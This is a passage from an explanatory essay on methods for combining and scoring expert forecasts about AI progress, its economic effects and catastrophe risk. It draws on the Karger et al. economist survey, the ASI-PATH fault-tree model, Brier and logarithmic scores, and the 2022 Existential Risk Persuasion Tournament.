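If a new model later leads AI researchers to think rapid progress is 50% likely, the combined forecast rises to 22.5%, and nobody has to ask the labour economists again. The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen.

### Fault trees and causal maps

A *fault tree* divides the question more finely. Engineers use fault trees for reactors and aircraft. They put the disaster at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. If the disaster happens only when several events all occur, they multiply the probabilities, as Carlsmith did with his six steps. If any one event would be enough, they work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 100%.

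Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied this approach to AI far more capable than people. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used the ASI-PATH model to study three disagreements between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel: whether people could evaluate an AI's values, whether people could build an AI with values they would approve of, and whether an AI could arrive at such values by itself.

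A much simpler tree, with invented numbers, shows what this adds to a list of disagreements. Suppose catastrophe requires failure on all three points.

| | Pessimist | Optimist | Pessimist's total with the optimist's answer on this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to build in good values | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| The AI doesn't develop them by itself | 90% | 30% | 17% |
| People don't notice in time | 70% | 50% | 36% |
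| Catastrophe | 50% | 6% | |

The last column shows where an argument between these two would be most useful. If they settled whether an AI would develop good values by itself, the pessimist could move from 50% to 17%. Settling whether people would notice in time would move him only to 36%.

Baum and colleagues found that differences in expert judgement can greatly change the estimated risk, and that the best policy depends on the points on which experts differ. For example, how tightly to confine an AI depends on the balance between people's ability to evaluate its values and their ability to build in good ones. That makes sense, because confinement is more useful if people can learn about the AI while it is confined.

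A tree is awkward to use when one cause affects several branches. Very fast progress, for example, would leave less time both to build in good values and to notice bad ones. A *causal map* handles this with an arrow from each cause to everything it affects. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project drew a large causal map for the debate on AI safety, linking hypotheses about how AI will develop to the ways it could go wrong.

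The drawback of causal maps is the number of questions they require. If an event has three yes-or-no causes, an expert must give its probability for each of the eight combinations, so a map with 20 such events needs 160 answers. LEAP's panellists took about eight minutes a question, and at that pace the map would take each expert 21 hours. Many of the combinations would also describe situations nobody has thought about. Causal maps are therefore more useful for finding out what a group disagrees about than for producing a final number, at least until someone cuts them down to the few links that matter most.

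### Averaging over models

Experts can also give probabilities to whole theories. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, ranging from 0.1% to 30%. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen such estimates with their assumptions. A reader who can't choose between them can give each a *credence*, the degree of belief that its model is the one to trust, and average the estimates using the credences as weights. The credences below are invented.

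| Model | Extra growth a year | Credence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 points | 30% | 0.45 |
| Korinek and Suh (2024), full automation within 20 years | About 16 points | 10% | 1.60 |
| Average | | | 2.09 |

The model with the lowest credence accounts for three-quarters of the average, and none of the three models predicts a value close to 2.09. Reporting the three possibilities with their weights, as a mixture, is better than reporting the average alone.

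The 10% also needs to be split into two probabilities, because Korinek and Suh's result is itself a conditional forecast that assumes AI will automate everything. A reader might think there is a 20% chance of full automation within 20 years and a 50% chance that the model is right if it happens, which multiply to 10%. AI researchers are better placed to judge the first probability, and economists the second. Even a model's makers may not fully believe its results. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, the lead author of *GATE*, saying that he does not personally predict average American growth of 30% over the next ten years, partly because the model may be wrong.

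Forecasters should update their credences as data arrive by multiplying each model's credence by the probability it gave to what then happened, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a modest model has 90% credence and gives a 5% chance to growth above 4% next year, while a fast model has 10% credence and gives it a 40% chance. If growth does exceed 4%, the products are 0.045 and 0.040, so the fast model's credence rises from 10% to 47%. In an ordinary year, with growth below 4%, its credence falls only to 6.6%. Since the main growth models give similar results while AI's savings are small, today's data can't yet do much to correct a bad choice of starting credences.

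### Sixty-nine economists and three futures

Karger and colleagues have made the fullest use of the scenario method on the economy, in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They wanted to know whether experts disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what it would do to the economy. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts finished it.

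Respondents first gave probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. The scenarios are nearly the same as LEAP's and describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person up to five days, and robot taxis can go wherever a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, compresses years of research into months or days, and runs robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more.

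To avoid LEAP's earlier mistake, the survey asked for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to the slow scenario, 47.4% to the moderate one and 14.0% to the rapid one.

They then forecast the American economy twice over, once overall and once assuming each scenario. These are the economists' medians:

| | Latest figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
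|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, ages 16 and over | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Even if machines outdo people at most work by the end of 2030, the median economist expects growth of 3.5% two decades later, which is less than America's average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. The forecast changes in labor force participation and wealth also have precedents. Participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, before most women had paid jobs, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in the late 1930s. Still, 3.5% growth would leave the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than the overall forecast implies.

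The other groups' medians for 2050 under rapid progress were not very different, except on growth:

| | Growth | Participation | Wealth of the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

The economists also expected that under rapid progress, labour's share of output would fall from 55% to 45% by 2050 and the median household's real income would rise from about $81,000 to $100,000. They expected unemployment of only 6%.

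The economists' most common reason for expecting so little growth was slow and uneven adoption, as happened with electrification, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they less clearly explain why growth would still be only 3.5% in the late 2040s, when firms would have had nearly twenty years to adopt AI that does most work better than people at no greater cost. The economists may be assuming strong bottlenecks in the remaining work. Their forecasts were also far from certain. For 2050 under rapid progress, the median 80% range was 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation.

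The study's "2030" growth rate covers 2025 to 2029, but its scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so much of the AI progress could come after the measured period. This makes the 2050 figures a better guide to what economists think highly capable AI would do.

The forecasts also depend on the weighting. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. One economist can count for 13 times as much as another. Weighting lowered the median forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%. Karger and colleagues correctly point out that this difference is small compared with the economists' own uncertainty, but it is almost half of the forecast fall from today's level.

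### Do the answers fit together?

A person's overall forecast should follow from her scenario forecasts. If each forecast is a mean, her overall mean must equal the average of her scenario means, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The economists' growth medians for 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%

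This rounds to 2.5%, which matches the overall forecast they gave. Economists can expect both impressive AI and ordinary growth because they think the likeliest scenarios would change growth by only a few tenths of a percentage point, and they give little weight to the one that would change it more. The same calculation for participation in 2050 gives 57.6%, compared with a stated 58.3%, a difference of about two million people at today's population.

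That difference doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because medians need not add up in this way. Take one forecaster who is 51% sure of growth of exactly 2% and 49% sure of exactly 10%. Her median is 2%, though the weighted average of her two scenarios is 5.9%. In a group, the median answer to each question can also come from a different person:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if not rapid | Growth if rapid | Overall |
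|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Noah | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Olga | 70% | 2% | 3% | 2.7% |
| Published summary | 30% (mean) | 2% (median) | 10% (median) | 2.8% (median) |

All three are consistent, yet combining the published figures gives 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%. Individual mistakes can also cancel out, making the summary look consistent when the answers behind it are not. The match at 2.5% is therefore mildly reassuring, but a proper test requires checking each person's answers.

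Karger and colleagues wrote to experts and superforecasters whose answers looked odd and let them make changes. They dropped any overall forecast that still lay outside the range of that person's three scenario forecasts. After these checks, only 261 of the 401 members of the public remained in the main growth results.

Some of the checks were loose. One flagged an overall forecast only if it differed from the weighted average by more than five times the forecast itself. Someone who answered 2.5% would pass unless her scenarios implied growth above 15% or a collapse. Another check flagged people who disagreed with more than 85% of respondents about the direction of AI's effect. Karger and colleagues told those flagged that they didn't have to change anything, but the letter could still push people towards the majority. Overall, the checks made little difference, lowering the economists' growth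 forecast for 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

### Splitting the variance into four

Two people may forecast different growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Each person is also uncertain about both the AI and its effects. Karger and colleagues measure these two sources of disagreement and two sources of uncertainty separately by dividing up the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

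Imagine picking a forecaster at random and then drawing a growth rate from her forecasts. Let *Y* be the growth rate, *I* the forecaster and *R* the scenario, which is either rapid or not. (The study merges slow and moderate, because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall.) A standard result, the law of total variance, divides the spread of *Y* into the average spread inside the scenarios and the spread between their means:

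V[*Y*] = E[V[*Y* | *R*]] + V[E[*Y* | *R*]]

Here V stands for variance, E for the mean, and the vertical bar for "given". The same law, applied to forecasters inside each scenario, splits the first term in two:

E[V[*Y* | *R*]] = E[V[*Y* | *R*, *I*]] + E[V[E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*]]

The first part is each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth when she knows the scenario. The second is the disagreement between forecasters' means for the same scenario.

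The spread between scenarios depends on the gap *d* between mean growth in the rapid scenario and mean growth otherwise, and on each forecaster's probability *p* of the rapid scenario:

V[E[*Y* | *R*]] = *d*² × (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) + *d*² × (variance of *p*)

The first part is each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and the second is disagreement between forecasters about how likely rapid progress is.

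Karger and colleagues give an example with two forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Both have a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise. The mean forecast for the rapid scenario is 7.6%, because A gives that scenario four times B's probability and so gets four times the weight. The mean for the other scenario, weighted the same way, is 2.24%. The difference between the means, *d*, is 5.36, and *d*² is 28.7. The forecasters' uncertainty about growth within each scenario adds 0.47 to the variance of the combined forecast, and their disagreement about it adds 0.19. Their uncertainty about which scenario will happen adds 4.74, which is *d*² times the average of *p*(1 − *p*),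 0.165. Their disagreement about the probability of rapid progress adds 0.65, which is *d*² times the variance of *p*, 0.0225.

| Part of the variance | A and B | Economists, growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 11% | 0.3% |

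The real economists are almost the reverse of A and B. Most of the spread in their forecasts is uncertainty that each economist would still have if she knew how AI progress would turn out. Nearly all their disagreement is about growth within a scenario. They disagree more about participation in 2050, but there too disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the spread and disagreement about AI progress for only 0.2%.

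### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had reached the opposite view, that forecasters mostly share the same economic reasoning but disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow. If he is right, better measurements of AI progress would settle much of the argument. If Karger and colleagues are right, people would still be arguing after AGI arrived, and data on how firms use AI would help more.

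The formula for the fourth part shows that the result depends on the economists' shared belief that rapid progress would barely change growth. The published figures imply that *d* is only about one percentage point. Since *d* is squared, even strong disagreement about the chance of rapid progress adds little variance. With the same probabilities and a gap of about seven points, disagreement about AI would add as much variance as disagreement about its effects. People who expect rapid AI to bring double-digit growth have gaps of that size, so the dispute among them could easily be about AI, as Cunningham says.

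The study's most serious limit may be that each scenario bundles research, software, creative work and robots. The rapid scenario also covers everything from AI that just passes the threshold to AI far beyond it. Two economists may both answer for "rapid" while one pictures brilliant software with clumsy robots and the other pictures robots that can do any job. Their difference would then count as a disagreement about economics, when they actually disagree about AI. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same direction, towards faster mental and slower physical progress. That reduces the problem for robots, but economists could still differ on how far past the threshold AI would go.

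Merging slow and moderate progress also hides disagreement about AI. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. Median growth was 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Two economists who gave the slow scenario 17% and 60% would therefore differ by about 0.3 percentage points in the merged scenario, even if they agreed about growth under each scenario. This suggests that the merger moved one or two per cent of the total variance from disagreement about AI to disagreement about effects, which is several times the reported 0.3% but well below 16.1%.

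The cap on extreme forecasts works the other way. To stop a few answers from dominating the variance, Karger and colleagues treated any growth forecast above 10% as 10%. Suppose five people expect 3%, 3%, 4%, 4% and 30% growth under rapid progress, and all expect 2% otherwise. The cap cuts *d*² to about a sixth of its uncapped value, and the variance of the rapid-progress forecasts to about a sixteenth. So in cases like this, removing the cap would strengthen the conclusion that forecasters disagree about the effects of rapid progress.

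Dropping inconsistent answers probably reduces the measured role of AI. An economist who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects growth of about 8% if it happens, can't consistently give growth only a 10% chance of exceeding 5%, so the analysis drops her answers. Someone whose growth forecasts differ little between scenarios, or who thinks rapid progress is unlikely, can hardly make this mistake. The rule therefore tends to remove the people whose forecasts depend most on AI progress. It removed 7% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, too few to have changed the result much, but 22% of the AI experts'.

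The survey pages also displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to it. That would shrink both *d* and the disagreement about effects, but it isn't clear which would shrink more. The scenario question displayed LEAP's earlier predictions of how its panel would vote, which were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. Respondents who started from those numbers would have given more similar forecasts of AI progress. Showing the displays to only half the sample would measure both effects.

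The conclusion probably still holds among economists. The best evidence comes from LEAP, which asked its own panel many of the same questions in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the figure in the main study, yet the median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both groups. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found a similar pattern in the debate about existential risk, without using numerical forecasts. Across 7,477 pairs of opinions, 37% of the points of divergence were causal claims, 25% were forecasts and 19% were factual claims, although factual claims made up 39% of all premises.

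But Cunningham was explaining the spread of published forecasts, which run up to 30% a year, and almost nobody in the survey expected a rate near that. He is right about part of the spread, since Acemoglu assumes far less automation than Korinek and Suh do. Even in that part, AI and economics are hard to separate, because Acemoglu's figure combines what AI could do with what firms would find profitable.

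### Counting the same idea twice

Panellists may have read the model with which their forecasts are combined, in which case the two sources of evidence are not independent. In the study by Karger and colleagues, 67 of the 69 economists qualified because they had published on the economics of AI, economic growth or technological change. Many of them must know Acemoglu's estimate and the models of explosive growth.

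Suppose a model says AI will add 0.1 points to growth, and everything else an economist knows suggests 1.1 points. She gives the two equal weight and answers 0.6. An analyst then averages her answer with the model and gets 0.35. The analyst meant to give the model half the weight, but it has received three-quarters: half directly, and half of the remaining half through the economist. In general, if experts already give a model a share *s* of the weight and the analyst adds it with weight *w*, its true weight is

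*w* + (1 − *w*) × *s*

Nobody knows *s* in practice, and many experts couldn't say how much a paper had influenced them.

Models also overlap. Cunningham's list shows that an IMF estimate for Europe uses Acemoglu's method with almost exactly his inputs: 19.9% of work exposed to AI, 23% of it worth automating and savings of 27%. A European Central Bank estimate uses the same method. The Bank for International Settlements took its assumption of 1.5 extra points a year partly from Goldman Sachs. Giving each of the fourteen forecasts equal credence would count Acemoglu's framework several times. It makes more sense to divide credence between frameworks first, and then among the versions of each.

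The cleanest way to avoid double counting is to ask experts only for a model's inputs, such as the share of work that AI will take over, and use the model to calculate the growth rate. Analysts can then compare the result with the experts' own growth forecasts without averaging the two. If organisers want to combine both, they can ask experts which models they relied on, then collect a second forecast from each after everyone has read the same summary of the theories. If the forecasts hardly change, the panel had probably already taken the theories into account or rejected them, so the analyst has little reason to add them again.

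### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

The difference between forecasts under slow and rapid progress may not be AI's effect, but Karger and colleagues treat it much like one when they estimate job losses. Labor force participation was 62% in February 2026. The economists' median forecasts for 2050 were 59.2% under slow progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. That 4.2-point difference equals about 11 million of today's 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

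They add that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways too, so the difference between the two conditional forecasts isn't a clean causal effect. A conditional forecast describes what we would expect if we learned that progress had been rapid, while a causal estimate describes what would happen if someone made progress rapid and changed nothing else.

The two can differ widely. Suppose peace and a trade war are equally likely. Rapid AI progress has a 25% chance in peace and a 5% chance in a trade war, because it depends on imported chips. Without rapid AI progress, growth would be 2.5% in peace and 1% in a trade war. Rapid AI progress would add 0.5 percentage points in either case.

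| | Chance that there is peace | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is rapid | 83% | 2.75% |
| Progress is not rapid | 44% | 1.66% |

The forecasts differ by 1.09 points, but AI causes only 0.5 of them. The other 0.59 arise because rapid AI progress is a sign of peace, and the economy does better in peace. Both forecasts are correct. An investor who wants to know how the economy will do in a world with rapid AI should use 2.75%, but a government that sped up AI during a trade war would gain only 0.5 points.

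Causation can also run from economic growth to AI progress, because a booming economy can pay for more data centres. A conditional forecast can even make AI look safer than it is. If governments let AI advance rapidly only after researchers have found a way to control it, the risk given rapid progress may be modest, but forcing rapid progress without that discovery would be very dangerous. Similarly, the higher risk of catastrophe that LEAP reports under rapid progress does not by itself measure how much a slowdown would reduce the risk.

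Organisers can get closer to a causal estimate by naming the other conditions. In the example, experts who forecast growth separately for peace and for a trade war would give a difference of 0.5 points in each case. This approach multiplies the number of questions and requires experts to know which conditions matter. Organisers can also describe an intervention, such as a law that halves the computing power available for training, and ask experts to assume that it happened for reasons unrelated to anything else in the forecast.

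Karger and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the effect of each of six policies in isolation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. The economists thought that retraining workers displaced by automation would raise labor force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point, or by one point under rapid progress, and 72% of them supported retraining. They expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation by two points. These estimates are still opinions, but they concern the effects of the policy itself. A plain conditional forecast for a world with a basic income might have shown much lower participation, because a government is more likely to introduce a basic income after many people have lost their jobs.

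## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Combining forecasts with theory doesn't help much if the forecasts are poor. The outcomes of some forecasts made about AI since 2021 are now known. Researchers grade these forecasts with a *scoring rule*, a formula that calculates a score from the stated probability and the outcome.

### Two scoring rules

The *Brier score* is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

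Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who was certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and an answer of 50% scores 0.25 either way. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a superforecaster median of 0.111 on two rounds of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark.

The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

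logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

A lower score is again better, and an answer of 50% scores 0.69. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores infinity, and her average stays infinite however well she forecasts afterwards.

Under both rules, forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Suppose Rosa thinks rain is 70% likely. If she answers *p*, she should expect a Brier score of

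0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*²

If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, her expected score depends on the probability she reports. When the score is the squared distance between her forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), lower is better, and she should expect 0.21 if she answers 70%, 0.25 if she answers 50% and 0.30 if she answers 100%. If the organisers used the plain distance instead, she would expect 0.42 for answering 70% but only 0.30 for answering 100%, so she would improve her expected score by pretending to be certain.

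The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on small probabilities. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and one in a million get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 1.00) but very different logarithmic scores (4.6 and 13.8). The logarithmic score therefore suits catastrophic risks better, since a government would respond very differently to those two forecasts. But with logarithmic scoring, one surprise can outweigh a hundred good forecasts.

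### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had forecast when this would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts (experts in the question's subject) 8.6%.

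| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Domain experts (8.6%) | Answer of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.835 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.77 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Brier score if AI had failed | 0.0005 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic score if AI had failed | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

Both groups would have scored much better by answering 50%. The experts did less badly, but one event is weak evidence that they are better forecasters. They gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If a reader had thought the two groups equally likely to have the right figure, they should now be 79% confident in the experts' figure. Even this assumes that one of the two figures was right.

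The medal also doesn't prove that 2.3% was a mistake. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries, so anyone who makes hundreds of such forecasts will see a few of the events happen. The difference between the two groups almost disappears in a longer record. If both had averaged 0.111 on 38 other questions, adding the Olympiad question would raise the superforecasters' average to 0.133 and the experts' to 0.130.

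### Calibration curves and simple rules

A *calibration curve* compares forecasts with outcomes across a forecaster's whole record. The analyst sorts the forecasts into groups, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots how often the events in each group happened against the group's average forecast. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If events he called 20% likely happen 40% of the time, the curve lies above the diagonal there.

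A reliable calibration curve requires many forecasts. Among 20 independent events that each have a 10% chance, about two should happen, but there is a 12% chance that none does and a 13% chance that at least four do. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve could easily show that 0% or 20% of these events happened, instead of 10%.

A good score may also mean only that the questions were easy. Someone who forecasts every month that no nuclear weapon will explode in a war will have an excellent Brier score without knowing anything about nuclear weapons. Analysts therefore compare forecasters with simple rules that anyone could follow. The "no change" rule predicts that next year's figure will equal this year's, and the "trend continues" rule extends the recent rate of change. One measure of the comparison is

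skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / simple rule's average score)

A forecaster who averages 0.12 on questions where the rule averages 0.10 has a skill of −20%.

Simple rules are hard to beat because most things change slowly, but they fail when something changes suddenly. A forecaster who applied "no change" to the Olympiad would have given AI no chance of gold and received an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Many forecasts about AGI concern sudden changes, so a rule that does well on average could still do badly on them.

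### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, partly to find out whether people with opposing views about threats to humanity could persuade each other. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 169 participants, divided about evenly between superforecasters and experts.

Participants made forecasts in four stages. They first worked alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and could revise their answers after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. In the last stage, each team also read another team's forecasts and reasons. Participants could win money for persuasive written arguments, for accurate short-run forecasts and for predicting what other participants would say.

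| Median forecast, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

As in LEAP's questions, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

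The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (2.13%). But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that people who rated AI risk high also tended to rate the risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons high, so a general sense of how dangerous the world is probably explains part of the disagreement. The gap was large for engineered pandemics too. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the forecasts into yearly death rates. The superforecasters' figure equals an additional pandemic as deadly as Covid was in 2021 every 48 years, and the experts' figure equals one every two and a half years.

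Months of argument hardly changed either group's views. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, who thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. They asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15, but he would have preferred to discuss a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. One participant commenting on the institute's announcement recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and that by then there were only written notes to go by. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

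Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a psychological explanation: people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they won't soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is suggestive, but someone who honestly believes that only far more capable AI would be dangerous should also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

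The groups disagreed partly about whether powerful AI would come. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction caused by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. On a logarithmic scale, that closes a little under half of the gap with the experts' 3%, and less if the experts would also have raised their forecast on the same assumption. The rest of the disagreement must be about what AGI would do. In May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most didn't.

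### The first 38 answers

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI systems achieved.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
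| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results favour the experts, whose probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the true odds may be nearer 3 to 1.

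The experts' advantage also disappeared on other technologies. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This suggests that enthusiasm for their own subjects may explain the AI result just as well as superior knowledge does.

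Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile among tournament participants.

Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but none that it beat "the trend continues". Pooling forecasts improved accuracy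 much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters would have.

The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk to trust, but the correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of catastrophe or extinction was close to zero for every risk. This makes a strong link unlikely, but 38 questions measure skill too poorly to rule out a modest one. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), and chance can produce a correlation of that size in a group of 169 people.

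### Benchmarks and revenue

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a similar result from earlier contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. In mid-2021 he had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and they underestimated progress. They did so again in his contest for 2023. AI experts underestimated it even more, the reverse of the tournament's result, so neither group has been consistently better at forecasting AI.

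Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of over 400 people. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The last column below adds a comparison with the "no change" rule.

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Closer to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Forecast |
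| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Forecast, narrowly |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Forecast |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Forecast |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Forecast |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Forecast |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | No change |

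These forecasters did better than a prediction of "no change" on everything except public opinion. They forecast only a year ahead, and most of the questions were about things that were changing fast, where predicting no change works worst. They had also followed AI more closely than most people do.

The forecasters did less well on risk ratings. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models during the year, and it raised three. The median forecaster had given a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents had argued that models could not give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time.

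The revenue forecasts were the furthest off, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19 billion.

Accurate benchmark forecasts don't show who is right about AGI, because people can predict the same test scores and disagree about how much the tests matter. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030, the group's median date, scored just as well as those who expected it sooner. The group as a whole was about right on benchmarks, but the AI Futures Project points out that it would be naive to conclude from this that the 2030 median is about right too.

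At almost the same time, LEAP's experts were too cautious. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports. A reader commented on that report that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where the experts expected about two. Even so, the experts had expected that score to take five years.

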